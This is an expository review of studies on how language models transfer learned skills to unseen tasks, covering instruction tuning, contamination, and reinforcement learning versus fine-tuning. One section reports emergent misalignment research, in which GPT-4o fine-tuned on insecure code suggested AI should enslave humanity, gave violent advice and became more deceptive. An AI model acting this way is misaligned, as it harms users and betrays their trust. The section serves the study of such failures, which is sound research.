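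Two models could therefore satisfy the guarantee equally well even if one unscrambled words correctly and the other produced nonsense. To explain success on a new kind of task, we must also assume that what a network learns by predicting familiar text works on unfamiliar text. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) still describe theoretical understanding of large language models as "nascent" in their survey *Beyond the Black Box*, but this assumption about transfer can be tested without a finished theory by controlling which tasks the training data contain.

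## FLAN: withholding whole task categories from training

Nobody had chosen which tasks GPT-3's training text would contain. Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google (2021) did choose, training a model on some task categories and testing it on one they had left out. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* calls the model FLAN, short for "Finetuned Language Net". The researchers controlled only the instruction tuning, not the earlier pretraining on ordinary web text, which is the main reason to doubt what the experiment shows.

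### How the experiment worked

Wei and colleagues started from LaMDA-PT, a model with 137 billion weights pretrained on 2.49 trillion tokens of web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia, including some computer code. They collected 62 public datasets and sorted them into 12 categories, such as translation, sentiment analysis, reading comprehension and natural language inference.

For each dataset they wrote ten templates, which are instructions with gaps for the particular example. Most templates put the original task in different words, but up to three turned it around, for instance by asking for a film review instead of a judgement of one. The experiment then went as follows:

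1. Choose a category to test and remove all its datasets, along with any category that resembles it too closely.

2. Fine-tune LaMDA-PT on everything that remains, putting each example into a randomly chosen template. No dataset contributes more than 30,000 examples.

3. Test the model on the withheld category, with an instruction but no worked examples.

4. Return to the original LaMDA-PT weights and repeat for the next category.

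Some earlier studies had called a task unseen if the dataset was new, so an inference dataset could count as unseen even for a model trained on another one. Wei and colleagues' rule is much stricter, and it means that "FLAN" is several models, one for each withheld category. Because FLAN's scores come from different sets of weights, they are better evidence of transfer than of breadth.

### Inference as the withheld category

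To test the model on natural language inference, Wei and colleagues also removed the paraphrase datasets from training, because deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing is close to deciding whether one implies the other. They trained the model on translation, sentiment analysis, commonsense questions and other categories, then had it judge inference from an instruction alone. A prompt might contain the sentence "The judge called the lawyer", a question about whether it follows that the lawyer called the judge, and the permitted answers.

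On ANLI, where GPT-3 had stayed close to the 33% expected from guessing, FLAN scored 47.7%, 43.9% and 47.0% in the three rounds. LaMDA-PT had scored between 39% and 40% in each. In the third round, FLAN beat a BERT model trained on the task, which scored 43.5%. On MNLI, however, FLAN scored 51.1%, compared with 92.2% for a model trained on MNLI's own examples, so training on other categories helped, but far less than training on inference.

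FLAN's best-known result is that it beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. For that count, Wei and colleagues used whichever template did best on each dataset's development questions, so labelled examples from the withheld category had a small influence. GPT-3 also differed from FLAN in size and pretraining data. LaMDA-PT is a better comparison because it is the same model before instruction tuning. The table shows some of the scores. Translation is scored in BLEU, and the rest are percentages of correct answers. FLAN's scores are averages over its templates.

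| Test | Withheld category | LaMDA-PT, no examples | LaMDA-PT, 5 or 10 examples | FLAN, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian to English | Translation | 9.7 | 37.5 | 36.8 |
| TriviaQA | Factual questions from memory | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| ANLI, round 1 | Inference | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |
| ANLI, round 2 | Inference | 39.9 | 37.5 | 43.9 |
| StoryCloze | Choosing the end of a short story | 79.5 | 83.7 | 92.2 |

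On translation and trivia, LaMDA-PT reached FLAN's score with only a few examples in the prompt. As with GPT-3's Romanian, the ability must already have been in the weights, and instruction tuning made the model use it on request. On ANLI, examples did not help LaMDA-PT but fine-tuning on other task categories did, which looks more like an improvement in the ability itself. That pattern did not hold on SNLI, another inference benchmark and an older one, where FLAN scored 43.0% without examples and LaMDA-PT scored 54.7% with them.

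### What the gains depended on

To test whether the number of training categories mattered, Wei and colleagues withheld three categories and fine-tuned on one of the others, then two, and so on up to seven. The average score on the withheld categories rose with each addition except sentiment analysis, and it had not levelled off at seven. They added the categories in a fixed order, starting with those that had the most datasets, so it is unclear from this experiment which ones helped most.

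The written instructions also mattered. In one variant, the researchers fine-tuned on bare inputs and outputs, so a translation example was just an English sentence followed by a French one. When tested with full instructions, this model averaged 37.3 over four withheld categories, compared with 55.2 for FLAN and about 38.5 for LaMDA-PT, so it showed no gain from fine-tuning. In another variant, each input began with the name of its task and dataset, and the average was about 47. This variant kept roughly half of FLAN's gain over LaMDA-PT without any sentence telling the model what to do.

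Instruction tuning helped the models with 68 and 137 billion weights, but it made those with 8 billion or fewer worse at the withheld tasks. Wei and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning tasks used up the smaller models' capacity. Instruction tuning also did little for commonsense and coreference tasks (working out what a pronoun refers to) when the test was to complete a sentence, because models already learn to complete text during pretraining. FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three of seven such datasets, although its gain on one of them, StoryCloze, was large.

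### Two other experiments with withheld categories

Webson, Raffel and colleagues ran a similar experiment at about the same time, described in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021). Their model, T0, has 11 billion weights and builds on T5, an earlier Google model. They withheld inference, coreference, sentence completion and word-sense questions from training all at once, so a single trained model produced all the scores. T0 matched or beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets, with a sixteenth of the weights. Its median score on RTE, an inference benchmark where guessing scores 50%, was 81%, compared with 52% for the same model without instruction tuning.

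Webson and colleagues reported the median over all their prompts instead of picking the best wording for each test. This is stricter than the method behind FLAN's 20 of 25. They also tried ten prompts on GPT-3 for RTE. The wording from GPT-3's paper gave 58.8%, and the other nine gave a median of 53%. A comparison with GPT-3 that uses a single prompt can therefore depend heavily on the prompt.

As with FLAN, instructions did not help T0 with sentence completion. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, T0's median score was 34% with instructions and 58% without them. The results for small models differed from FLAN's. Webson and colleagues found gains with only 3 billion weights, and they suggest that T5's different pretraining or their more varied prompts might be the reason. But the gains were uneven. The small T0 chose the right story ending 85% of the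 time but scored no better than guessing on ANLI.

They also kept paraphrase datasets in the training mixture, which FLAN's designers had considered too close to inference. They argue that a paraphrase requires implication in both directions, and that earlier work found training on paraphrases first made a model worse at RTE. They concede that some of their question-answering datasets could contain inference or coreference questions. Such overlap matters, because *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025), which used FLAN's categories to sort test tasks by their closeness to the tuning tasks, found that closeness consistently affected performance.

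*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) used far more tasks. Its 88 contributors assembled 1,616 tasks in 76 categories, and the researchers withheld 12 of those categories, containing 154 tasks. They also excluded any training task that shared a source dataset with a test task, which left 757 training tasks for the English experiment. Each prompt contained a definition of the task and two worked examples, so this was a few-shot test. The researchers scored the model's answers with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

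| Model or method | Billions of weights | Score on withheld English tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the answer from an example | none | 28.5 |
| T5, no instruction tuning | 11 | 30.2 |
| T0 | 11 | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT | 175 | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct, trained on the 757 tasks | 11 | 62.0 |
| T5 trained on the withheld tasks themselves | 11 | 74.3 |

Tk-Instruct is Wang and colleagues' own model. InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further to follow instructions. Its training data are not public, so it may have trained on some of these tasks. As with FLAN, more training tasks helped, and each doubling of the number of tasks raised the score by about the same amount. Adding examples of each task stopped helping at about 64 per task, as one might expect if the model was mainly learning how to use a prompt.

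T0's poor score is further evidence of this. It had done well on its own withheld categories, but here it barely improved on plain T5, and Wang and colleagues suspect their instructions were too different in style from those T0 had trained on. They found a similar problem in their own models. A smaller Tk-Instruct trained only on definitions scored 45.0 when the test prompts contained definitions, while one trained only on pairs of examples scored 22.4 on the same prompts. Models evidently do better on a new category partly because they are familiar with the prompt format.

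### What pretraining had already covered

The main objection to all three experiments is that the researchers withheld the category from instruction tuning but not from the web text used in pretraining. Webson and colleagues themselves note that many websites consist of trivia questions and answers, which is the data a developer would use to train a model for trivia. They hypothesise that explicit examples like these play a large role in zero-shot ability.

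Comparing FLAN with LaMDA-PT partly addresses this. Both have the same pretraining, so any improvement is transfer from the other categories. But the comparison does not show what transferred. If LaMDA-PT had already learned to translate from web text, fine-tuning on summaries and film reviews may only have taught it to translate when told to. The design cannot distinguish this from learning a new ability from related ones, although other evidence sometimes helps, such as the few-shot scores for translation and ANLI.

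Searches of the pretraining text for test questions make copied answers an unlikely explanation for the ANLI gains. The searches didn't cover other exercises of the same type, however, so the models may still have practised the task in pretraining. Wei and colleagues repeated GPT-3's contamination check and found overlaps with nearly all the questions in the first two rounds of ANLI, but over 97% of those overlaps were in the premises, which come from Wikipedia, and not in the hypotheses the model had to judge. T0's pretraining text is public, and Webson and colleagues found only 6 of 1,000 ANLI hypotheses in it.

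Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, used release dates instead. Task contamination means that the training data include examples of a task, even if they don't include the test questions. They tested 12 models, including several versions of GPT-3 and open models such as LLaMA, on 16 classification datasets, and noted whether each dataset came out before or after the model's training text was collected. For each model and dataset, they checked whether the model did better than always giving the most common label.

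Models beat the trivial rule much more often on the older datasets. Li and Flanigan also tested for exposure to each dataset by asking the models to produce training examples from it. In 51 pairs of model and dataset, the dataset was newer than the model's training text and the model produced no such examples. The model beat the rule by a statistically significant margin in only one of those pairs.

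Newer datasets might simply be harder. Li and Flanigan removed tasks known to be difficult for language models and found that fine-tuned models did about as well on the recent datasets as on the old ones. A bigger weakness is that the open models scored close to the trivial rule even on old datasets, so their failures on new ones could reflect a general lack of ability and have nothing to do with contamination. Models without instruction tuning also can't follow a request for examples, so their failure to produce any is not evidence that they never trained on the task.

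Some of the new datasets also belong to familiar task categories. One concerns inference from legal wills, and two others concern sentiment in political news. If training on inference or sentiment tasks had been enough, the models should have coped with these. The result suggests that they did well on older tests partly because they were familiar with particular datasets. These models are long out of date, though, and current ones do far better on at least some new material, such as the inference pairs that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis wrote.

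### Keeping a category out of pretraining

A stricter experiment would also remove the category from pretraining, and would use a public training set so that others could check the removal. Public data alone are not enough. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a model with open training data and held-out benchmarks, but "held-out" there means that the developers did not use those benchmarks to make decisions, not that they removed similar tasks from the training text.

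Training only on old text is a cruder way to withhold a category. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, when there were no digital computers. They tested a series of such models on writing short Python programs and compared them with models of the same design trained on web text. Each prompt contained a few Python functions as examples, and a problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts worked.

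The models trained on old text did far worse than their modern counterparts, although they improved slowly with size. The correct programs they wrote were all either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best one, the model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. A one-character change is weak evidence for that, though the model did have to choose the right one.

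Training coverage seems to account for most of a modern model's programming ability. Some of the gap may instead come from the many errors that computer transcription leaves in the text of old books. But Talkie came close to its modern twin on basic language and number tasks, so poor text alone probably does not explain such a large difference in programming.

The separation was not perfect either. Talkie could name laws from Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, so some later text had got through the filters. Outsiders could not check the training data for stray programming material, because the data were not public when Willison (2026) wrote about the release that April.

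Luo, Shinnick and colleagues have since released TypewriterLM, a model with 7 billion weights, and its training text, 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913 (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). The model answered 43% of a set of easy school science questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing and 77% for a smaller modern model. But people wrote about science before 1913, so science was not a withheld category, and the evaluation did not include one. No published study appears to have repeated FLAN's test on a model whose whole training set is public. Giving TypewriterLM the Python problems would come close, and anyone could then search its training text for the source of a correct answer.

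## Training on mathematics or code and testing on everything else

FLAN's designers tested transfer by leaving task categories out of training. Other researchers train a pretrained model further on one subject and test it on everything else. Any change in performance outside that subject is transfer. They usually choose mathematics because a program can check the final answers.

### Worked solutions or the model's own attempts

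In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of training a model on the same mathematics problems. They started from Qwen3-14B-Base, an Alibaba model with 14 billion weights and no instruction tuning, and trained two versions on about 47,000 problems. They fine-tuned one on solutions written by a larger Qwen model, keeping only those that reached the right answer. They trained the other with reinforcement learning, rewarding attempts with a correct final answer.

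| Test | Task | Base model | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | Healthcare questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA | Conversation about a passage | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
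| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | Spotting invented facts | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning raised every score in the table. Fine-tuning did almost as well on mathematics and slightly better on planning, but made the model worse at programming and much worse at the last four tests, which need little reasoning. Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 published models and found the same tendency, although those models differ in many other ways.

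A likely reason is that fine-tuning raises the probability of another model's text, token by token, even where the trained model would have written something different. Reinforcement learning only reinforces text that the model produced itself, so it changes the model less. Huan and colleagues measured how far each method moved the model's next-token probabilities, using KL divergence, which is zero if nothing has changed. On IFEval prompts it was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after one form of fine-tuning. They also asked both models for a resignation email. In the fine-tuned model's response, 158 tokens had a different rank from the one the base model gave them, compared with 14 in the response of the model trained with reinforcement learning. The 158 included many uses of "Wait", "Maybe" and "Alternatively", which are habits from solving mathematics.

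Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, measured five component skills (calculating, listing cases, simulating a process, recalling facts and catching errors) in models trained in these two ways. Reinforcement learning kept the skills roughly in balance, while fine-tuning strengthened one or two and pushed others below the base model's level. Both methods transferred only weakly to tasks that need little reasoning. The study uses Huan and colleagues' models and shares an author with their paper, so it is not an independent check.

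Some of the gains outside mathematics probably have little to do with reasoning. The base model scored 10.0 on CoQA, far below GPT-3's score in 2020. A recent model can surely read a short passage, so the base model was more likely failing to answer in a form the scoring program accepts. Training on mathematics may have taught it to give a short answer and stop, as instruction tuning taught LaMDA-PT to translate on request.

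The gain on ACPBench is also doubtful. Huan and colleagues found a gain of 55 points, but a later study of the same base model found a gain of 12, from 54.3 before reinforcement learning to 66.1 after it. The discrepancy affects Huan and colleagues' summary measure, the Transferability Index, which divides the average relative gain outside mathematics by the average relative gain in mathematics and multiplies by 100. The same gain in points is a larger relative gain when the starting score is lower. Their reinforcement-learning model has an index of 79.6 on the other reasoning tests, but only about 15 without ACPBench.

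### Six subjects, one at a time

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to two Qwen2.5 base models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, using 3,000 examples from one subject at a time. The examples came from their dataset, Guru, which covers mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation", which means working out a program's output or input without running it. They then tested each trained model on all six subjects.

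The models improved readily at mathematics, programming and science even when the training examples came from another subject. They improved little at logic and simulation without training examples from those subjects. The same was true of tables, except that the larger model improved modestly. Training on other subjects raised scores on easy mathematics and programming tests, but it helped much less on competition-level tests.

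Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that pretraining had covered mathematics, programming and science heavily, so almost any reinforcement learning could bring out abilities the model already had. They think the model had to learn more of the other three subjects from the new examples. If so, transfer shows up mainly in subjects that pretraining already covered well. They inferred this coverage rather than measured it. For each run, they also chose the saved copy of the model with the best average score across all the test tasks, which makes finding transfer somewhat more likely.

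They also trained the 7-billion-parameter model either on the full range of their mathematics problems or mainly on the harder ones. The harder set raised its AIME 2024 score from 15.8 to 21.7. But on HumanEval, a test of short, fairly easy programs, the model scored 73.1 with the harder set and 82.3 with the full range.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found almost no transfer out of mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights on the more than 50,000 mathematics problems in Guru, ordered from easy to hard. Scores on other mathematics tests rose, and larger models learned more from each problem. Scores on HumanEval and on SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, hardly changed at any model size. On the Zebra Puzzle, in which the solver uses a list of clues to match people with houses and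 jobs, the larger models got worse, most noticeably those with 14 billion weights.

The two studies used the same family of models and the same collection of problems, but their results may disagree because the length of training differed. Tan and colleagues trained on many more problems and reported scores throughout training, while Cheng, Hao and colleagues picked the best point in a shorter run. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained a model on hard mathematics, its accuracy on HumanEval fell sharply after about 100 steps. Training on mathematics may therefore improve programming at first and then reverse that gain as it continues, though neither study tested this directly.

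### The same problems, two base models

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, kept the training problems fixed and changed the base model. They trained two models, Qwen3-14B-Base again and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on 48,000 mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues' collection. Reinforcement learning ran for 200 steps, and in each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 512 problems. The table shows some of the scores before and after training.

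| Test | Task | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| CodeContests | Competition programming | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| ToolUse | Calling an outside program correctly | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
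| CoQA | Conversation about a passage | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

On 8 of the 14 tests outside mathematics, Gemma's and Qwen's scores moved in opposite directions. A few of these changes are under a point and mean little, but those on planning, tool use and common sense are large. The comparison is confounded because Gemma was already instruction-tuned and Qwen was not. Gemma therefore had less to gain from learning how to answer a question, and it also gained much less in mathematics.

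One ToolUse prompt was a request for five facts about axolotls. The base Qwen model made a single correct call to a fact-finding program. After training, it made the same call but then invented the rest of the exchange and repeated the call, so the scorer marked it wrong. The trained model could still choose the right tool, but it now tended to keep writing after the call.

These results also weaken the rule that gains from reinforcement learning spread to other tasks while fine-tuning harms performance on them. Huan and colleagues' reinforcement-learning model gained 5 points on HaluEval, but the model here, trained from the same base model on much the same problems, lost 6.7. Qwen scored 63.0 on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning on worked solutions, compared with 33.1 after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning also gave it a higher score on GPQA.

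Fine-tuning was still the more damaging method overall. It lowered Qwen's score on 10 of the 14 other tests and Gemma's on all 14. Both fine-tuned models scored exactly 0 on HaluEval, which has yes-or-no questions. Guessing would get about half of them right, so the models had probably stopped answering in the required form.

### Choosing among strategies

Cheng, Huang and colleagues attribute these mixed results to a change in which solution strategies a model uses. They collected 16 attempts at each of 240 questions from Qwen before reinforcement learning and another 16 after it. Another language model described the strategy in each attempt and grouped matching descriptions, without being told which version of Qwen had produced them.

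The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. One programming question asked for the smallest difference between two numbers that are at least a given distance apart in a list. Of the base model's 16 attempts, eight searched a sorted list, six compared pairs one by one, and two sorted the positions by value. After training, all 16 attempts searched a sorted list.

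Training removed some strategies, but 12.7% of the trained model's attempts used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. These strategies were not necessarily new to the model, because a sample of 16 attempts would miss a strategy the base model used 2% of the time in about 72% of cases.

Their mathematical account treats an answer as a choice of strategy followed by its execution. Reinforcement learning raises the odds of strategies that led to correct answers on the training problems. The change carries over to a new task according to how similar the model's internal representations of the two are. For one training problem and two strategies,

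odds on the new task after training = odds before × (factor by which the odds changed on the training problem)^c

where c measures the similarity. If c is 0, training has no effect on the new task. With many training problems, their factors multiply.

An invented example shows how this can help one task and harm another. Suppose a model has two strategies, writing equations and trying every case, and carries out both without error. Only equations work on the training problem, and training raises their use there from 50% to 90%, which multiplies the odds by 9. Now take two new puzzles, each with c = 1:

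- **Ticket prices:** only equations work, and the model used them 40% of the time. Success rises from 40% to 86%.
- **Seating plan:** only trying every case works, and the model did so 70% of the time. Success falls from 70% to 21%.

A second model might represent the seating puzzle as unrelated to the training problem, with c = 0, and keep its 70%. The same training can therefore affect two models differently.

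If training continues to its limit, the model uses only the strategies that training favoured most for tasks of that kind, in the same proportions to one another as before. This improves performance on a new task if the strategies that work there make up a larger share of the favoured group than of the model's original mix. If none of the favoured strategies work on the new task, the model fails at it.

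The account also suggests why fine-tuning does more damage. Reinforcement learning rewards any strategy that reaches the right answer, while fine-tuning trains the model to copy the one in the worked solution. If trying every case had also solved the training problem, reinforcement learning could have left the balance unchanged, but fine-tuning on solutions that used equations would still have shifted it. A Qwen model wrote the worked solutions, which may be why they harmed Gemma more.

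The theory assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it can't show that reinforcement learning never creates a new one. It also matches the benchmark scores only qualitatively. It explains how the two models could have diverged, but nobody used it to predict which tests each model would gain or lose on.

BoxNet, a planning puzzle about moving coloured boxes to their targets, is a harder test of whether training extends what a model can do. After Qwen was trained on mathematics alone, its success rate on a single attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. On one puzzle, Gemma's successes in 1,024 attempts rose from 0 to 749. Gemma may have learned a new strategy, or the base model may already have used that strategy too rarely for it to appear in the sample.

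On AIME 2024, by contrast, Qwen's single-attempt success rate doubled, but the number of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 27 to 25 out of 30. This is weak evidence that the model lost an ability, because the base model had solved one of the two missing problems only three times and the other only once.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Training on a narrow task can also change a model's behavior. In work first released in 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws that the user had not asked for. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, while the original rarely did, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the paper.

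The model also gave misaligned answers, meaning harmful answers or answers hostile to people, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, compared with none for the original model. When asked for philosophical reflections, it proposed that artificial intelligence should enslave humanity, and it sometimes answered other questions with violent advice. The researchers called the effect *emergent misalignment*.

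They also ran two controls, which *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not show the effect, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. Models fine-tuned on insecure code did not show it either when the requests gave a harmless educational reason for wanting the code, so the flaws alone were not enough. The effect apparently depended on the assistant giving the user bad code without being asked for it, and similar conduct can occur in a conversation about medicine or philosophy.

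Later studies reproduced the effect and found limits to it. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that Turner and colleagues produced it with medical, financial and extreme-sports data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models on thirteen training datasets and found that susceptibility varied widely and had no clear relation to model size. Deception increased most consistently. All the models also became less coherent, and some became less capable, so part of the change was general damage to the models.

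*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced the effect but found it sensitive to minor features of the data. A few examples of good behavior seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this depended largely on a difference in response length. After the researchers removed that difference, they could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied which questions the misconduct spreads to. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code or bad advice, in twelve combinations, and then tested them on 822 real user prompts that could be answered harmfully. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt was from the training examples in the base model's internal representations. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training examples drew more harmful answers, with an average correlation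 of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. In the original models, the correlation was close to zero.

That figure probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to any one prompt. Li and colleagues averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and, for each model, reported the layer with the strongest correlation. Their harmfulness ratings came from a language model whose scores correlated at only 0.60 with a person's.

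They also changed the format of the training data but kept its content, rewriting bad medical advice as short programs that return the advice, and insecure code as conversational advice. Such changes reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. The result for medical advice fits their account, since programs look less like the test questions. The result for insecure code fits it less well, because conversational advice should have brought the training data closer to those questions.

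These experiments are evidence that a model uses some of the same internal mechanisms for different tasks, since otherwise training it on code would not change its answers about philosophy. Li and colleagues looked for the internal change that accompanies misaligned answers. They found similar changes in models trained on medical and financial advice, but a nearly unrelated one in a model trained on insecure code, so the experiments don't show that bad conduct has a single internal cause. The experiments also show a change in behavior rather than ability, since GPT-4o could presumably already write a villain's speech before fine-tuning made it do so unasked.

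### When narrow training spreads

Training on mathematics or code alone most easily improves performance on other tasks that the base model can already do, but not reliably, such as passing easy programming tests and answering in the expected form. When the base model lacks the ability, the gains tend to stay within the subject it was trained on. On the Zebra Puzzle, two 7-billion-parameter models that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics scored about 1%. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained the same base model on all six Guru subjects, including puzzles of this type, and it scored 39.4%.

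But training on six subjects didn't make that model better at everything else. On IFEval and LiveBench, two tests outside the six subjects, it scored slightly below a model that another team had trained mainly on science and mathematics. The 32-billion-parameter version beat its rivals on LiveBench and roughly matched the best of them on IFEval. BoxNet is the clearest exception to the local pattern, because both base models solved more of its puzzles at least once after training on mathematics.

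Narrow training harms performance on another task when it strengthens a strategy or habit that is wrong for that task, as with the repeated tool call. Adding other subjects to the training can limit the harm. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained models on an equal mixture of all six subjects, and these matched or beat the models trained only on the subject being tested. But a mixture mainly protects performance on the subjects it includes. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to their mathematics data, Qwen's score on CodeContests rose from 23.6 to 30.2, while its score on IFEval fell further, from 59.6 to 56.7.

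This suggests that large language models get their breadth mainly from pretraining, and that later training changes which abilities a model uses and adds some where the training includes examples of them. As with FLAN, nobody controlled the pretraining text, so the researchers had to infer what each base model could already do from a limited sample of its answers.

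## Small models trained from scratch, and what task diversity does

Researchers can know exactly which tasks a small transformer was trained on if a program generates all of its training data, such as sequences of numbers, brackets or puzzle moves. This isn't possible with web text. The resulting models can do very few kinds of task, but researchers can use them to test whether training on a limited set of tasks teaches a procedure that works on others.

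### Linear regression from examples in the prompt

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers to work out a numerical rule from examples. Each task is a hidden list of eight coefficients, w. Each example consists of eight random inputs, x, and a result

y = w·x + noise

where w·x means multiplying each input by its coefficient and adding the products. The noise has a variance σ² of 0.25. A prompt holds up to 16 examples of one task, and the model predicts each result from the examples before it, much as GPT-3 did in its few-shot tests.

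The researchers drew M tasks at random and trained a model on those alone, with fresh inputs and noise every time. Their main model had 8 layers and trained on 128 million sequences. They varied M, then tested each model on new coefficients from the same random distribution. To interpret the results, they compared the model with two formulas. The first relies on having memorised the M training tasks, w₁ to w_M, and averages over them:

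ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

Here ŵ is the estimate of the coefficients, the sum inside the exponential runs over the examples in the prompt, and the pᵢ add up to one. A training task that fits the examples well gets most of the weight. The second formula is ridge regression, which ignores the training tasks and fits coefficients directly to the prompt, pulling them slightly towards zero:

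ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

X contains the inputs in the prompt, y contains their results, and I is the identity matrix. With one input per example, the formula simplifies to Σxy / (Σx² + σ²).

A made-up example shows the difference. There is one input and two training tasks, w = 1 and w = −1, and each method has to predict the result for x = 3.

| Task in the prompt | Examples (x, y) | Averaging over training tasks | Ridge regression | True value |
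|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, w = 1 | (1, 1.4) | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3 |
| New, w = 2 | (1, 2), (2, 4) | 3.0 | 5.7 | 6 |

On the familiar task, averaging ignores the noise in the single example because it allows only w = 1 or w = −1. On the new task, it gives w = 1, the nearer of the two, and more examples would never change that. Ridge regression gets closer to 2 with each example.

Averaging gives the lowest possible loss on the training tasks, so a perfectly trained model would use it. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer did behave that way, and was close to optimal on those tasks but poor at new ones. As the number of training tasks grew, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression, and it handled new tasks much better than averaging could with the same number of training tasks.

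The threshold appeared when the researchers trained the model for longer on the same tasks. With 2¹⁴ tasks (16,384) or somewhat fewer, extra training moved the model towards averaging and away from ridge regression. With 2¹⁵ (32,768) or more, it moved the model closer to ridge regression, even though averaging would have given a lower training loss. On tasks midway between two training tasks, a model trained on 32 tasks did no better than averaging, while one trained on 2¹⁵ matched ridge regression.

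Raventós and colleagues tested whether limited capacity had made the model remember the tasks only vaguely. They blurred the averaging formula by replacing each memorised task with a cloud of nearby ones, and chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than the blurred formula. They also trained a smaller model four times as long as before, and its threshold stayed between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks.

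The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of inputs doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. Penalising large weights during training lowered the threshold, while making the small model deeper or wider raised it, presumably because a larger model can memorise more tasks before a general method becomes the easier solution.

The test tasks are all linear regression, although Raventós and colleagues call them "fundamentally new". In this report's terms, they are new examples of a task category that the training covered thoroughly. The experiment shows how thorough coverage of a category can let a model do more than recall its training tasks, but it doesn't test transfer from one category to another.

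### How far the threshold holds

Later work confirms the basic transition. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2024) derives such a transition mathematically for a simplified transformer and reports matching behaviour in full transformers. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) extends this work to more structured training tasks. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports a similar transition in other settings, including one based on drawing balls from urns.

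The spread of the training tasks matters as well as their number. Each task's list of coefficients can be treated as a direction in space. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) describes models trained on tasks whose directions all lay within a certain angle of one pole of a sphere, then tested on tasks near the opposite pole. The models succeeded once the training region extended to about 120° from its pole, whatever the number of inputs. On an ordinary sphere, that region covers three quarters of the surface, so the models could handle tasks from a gap in their training, but only when the training covered most of the space around the gap.

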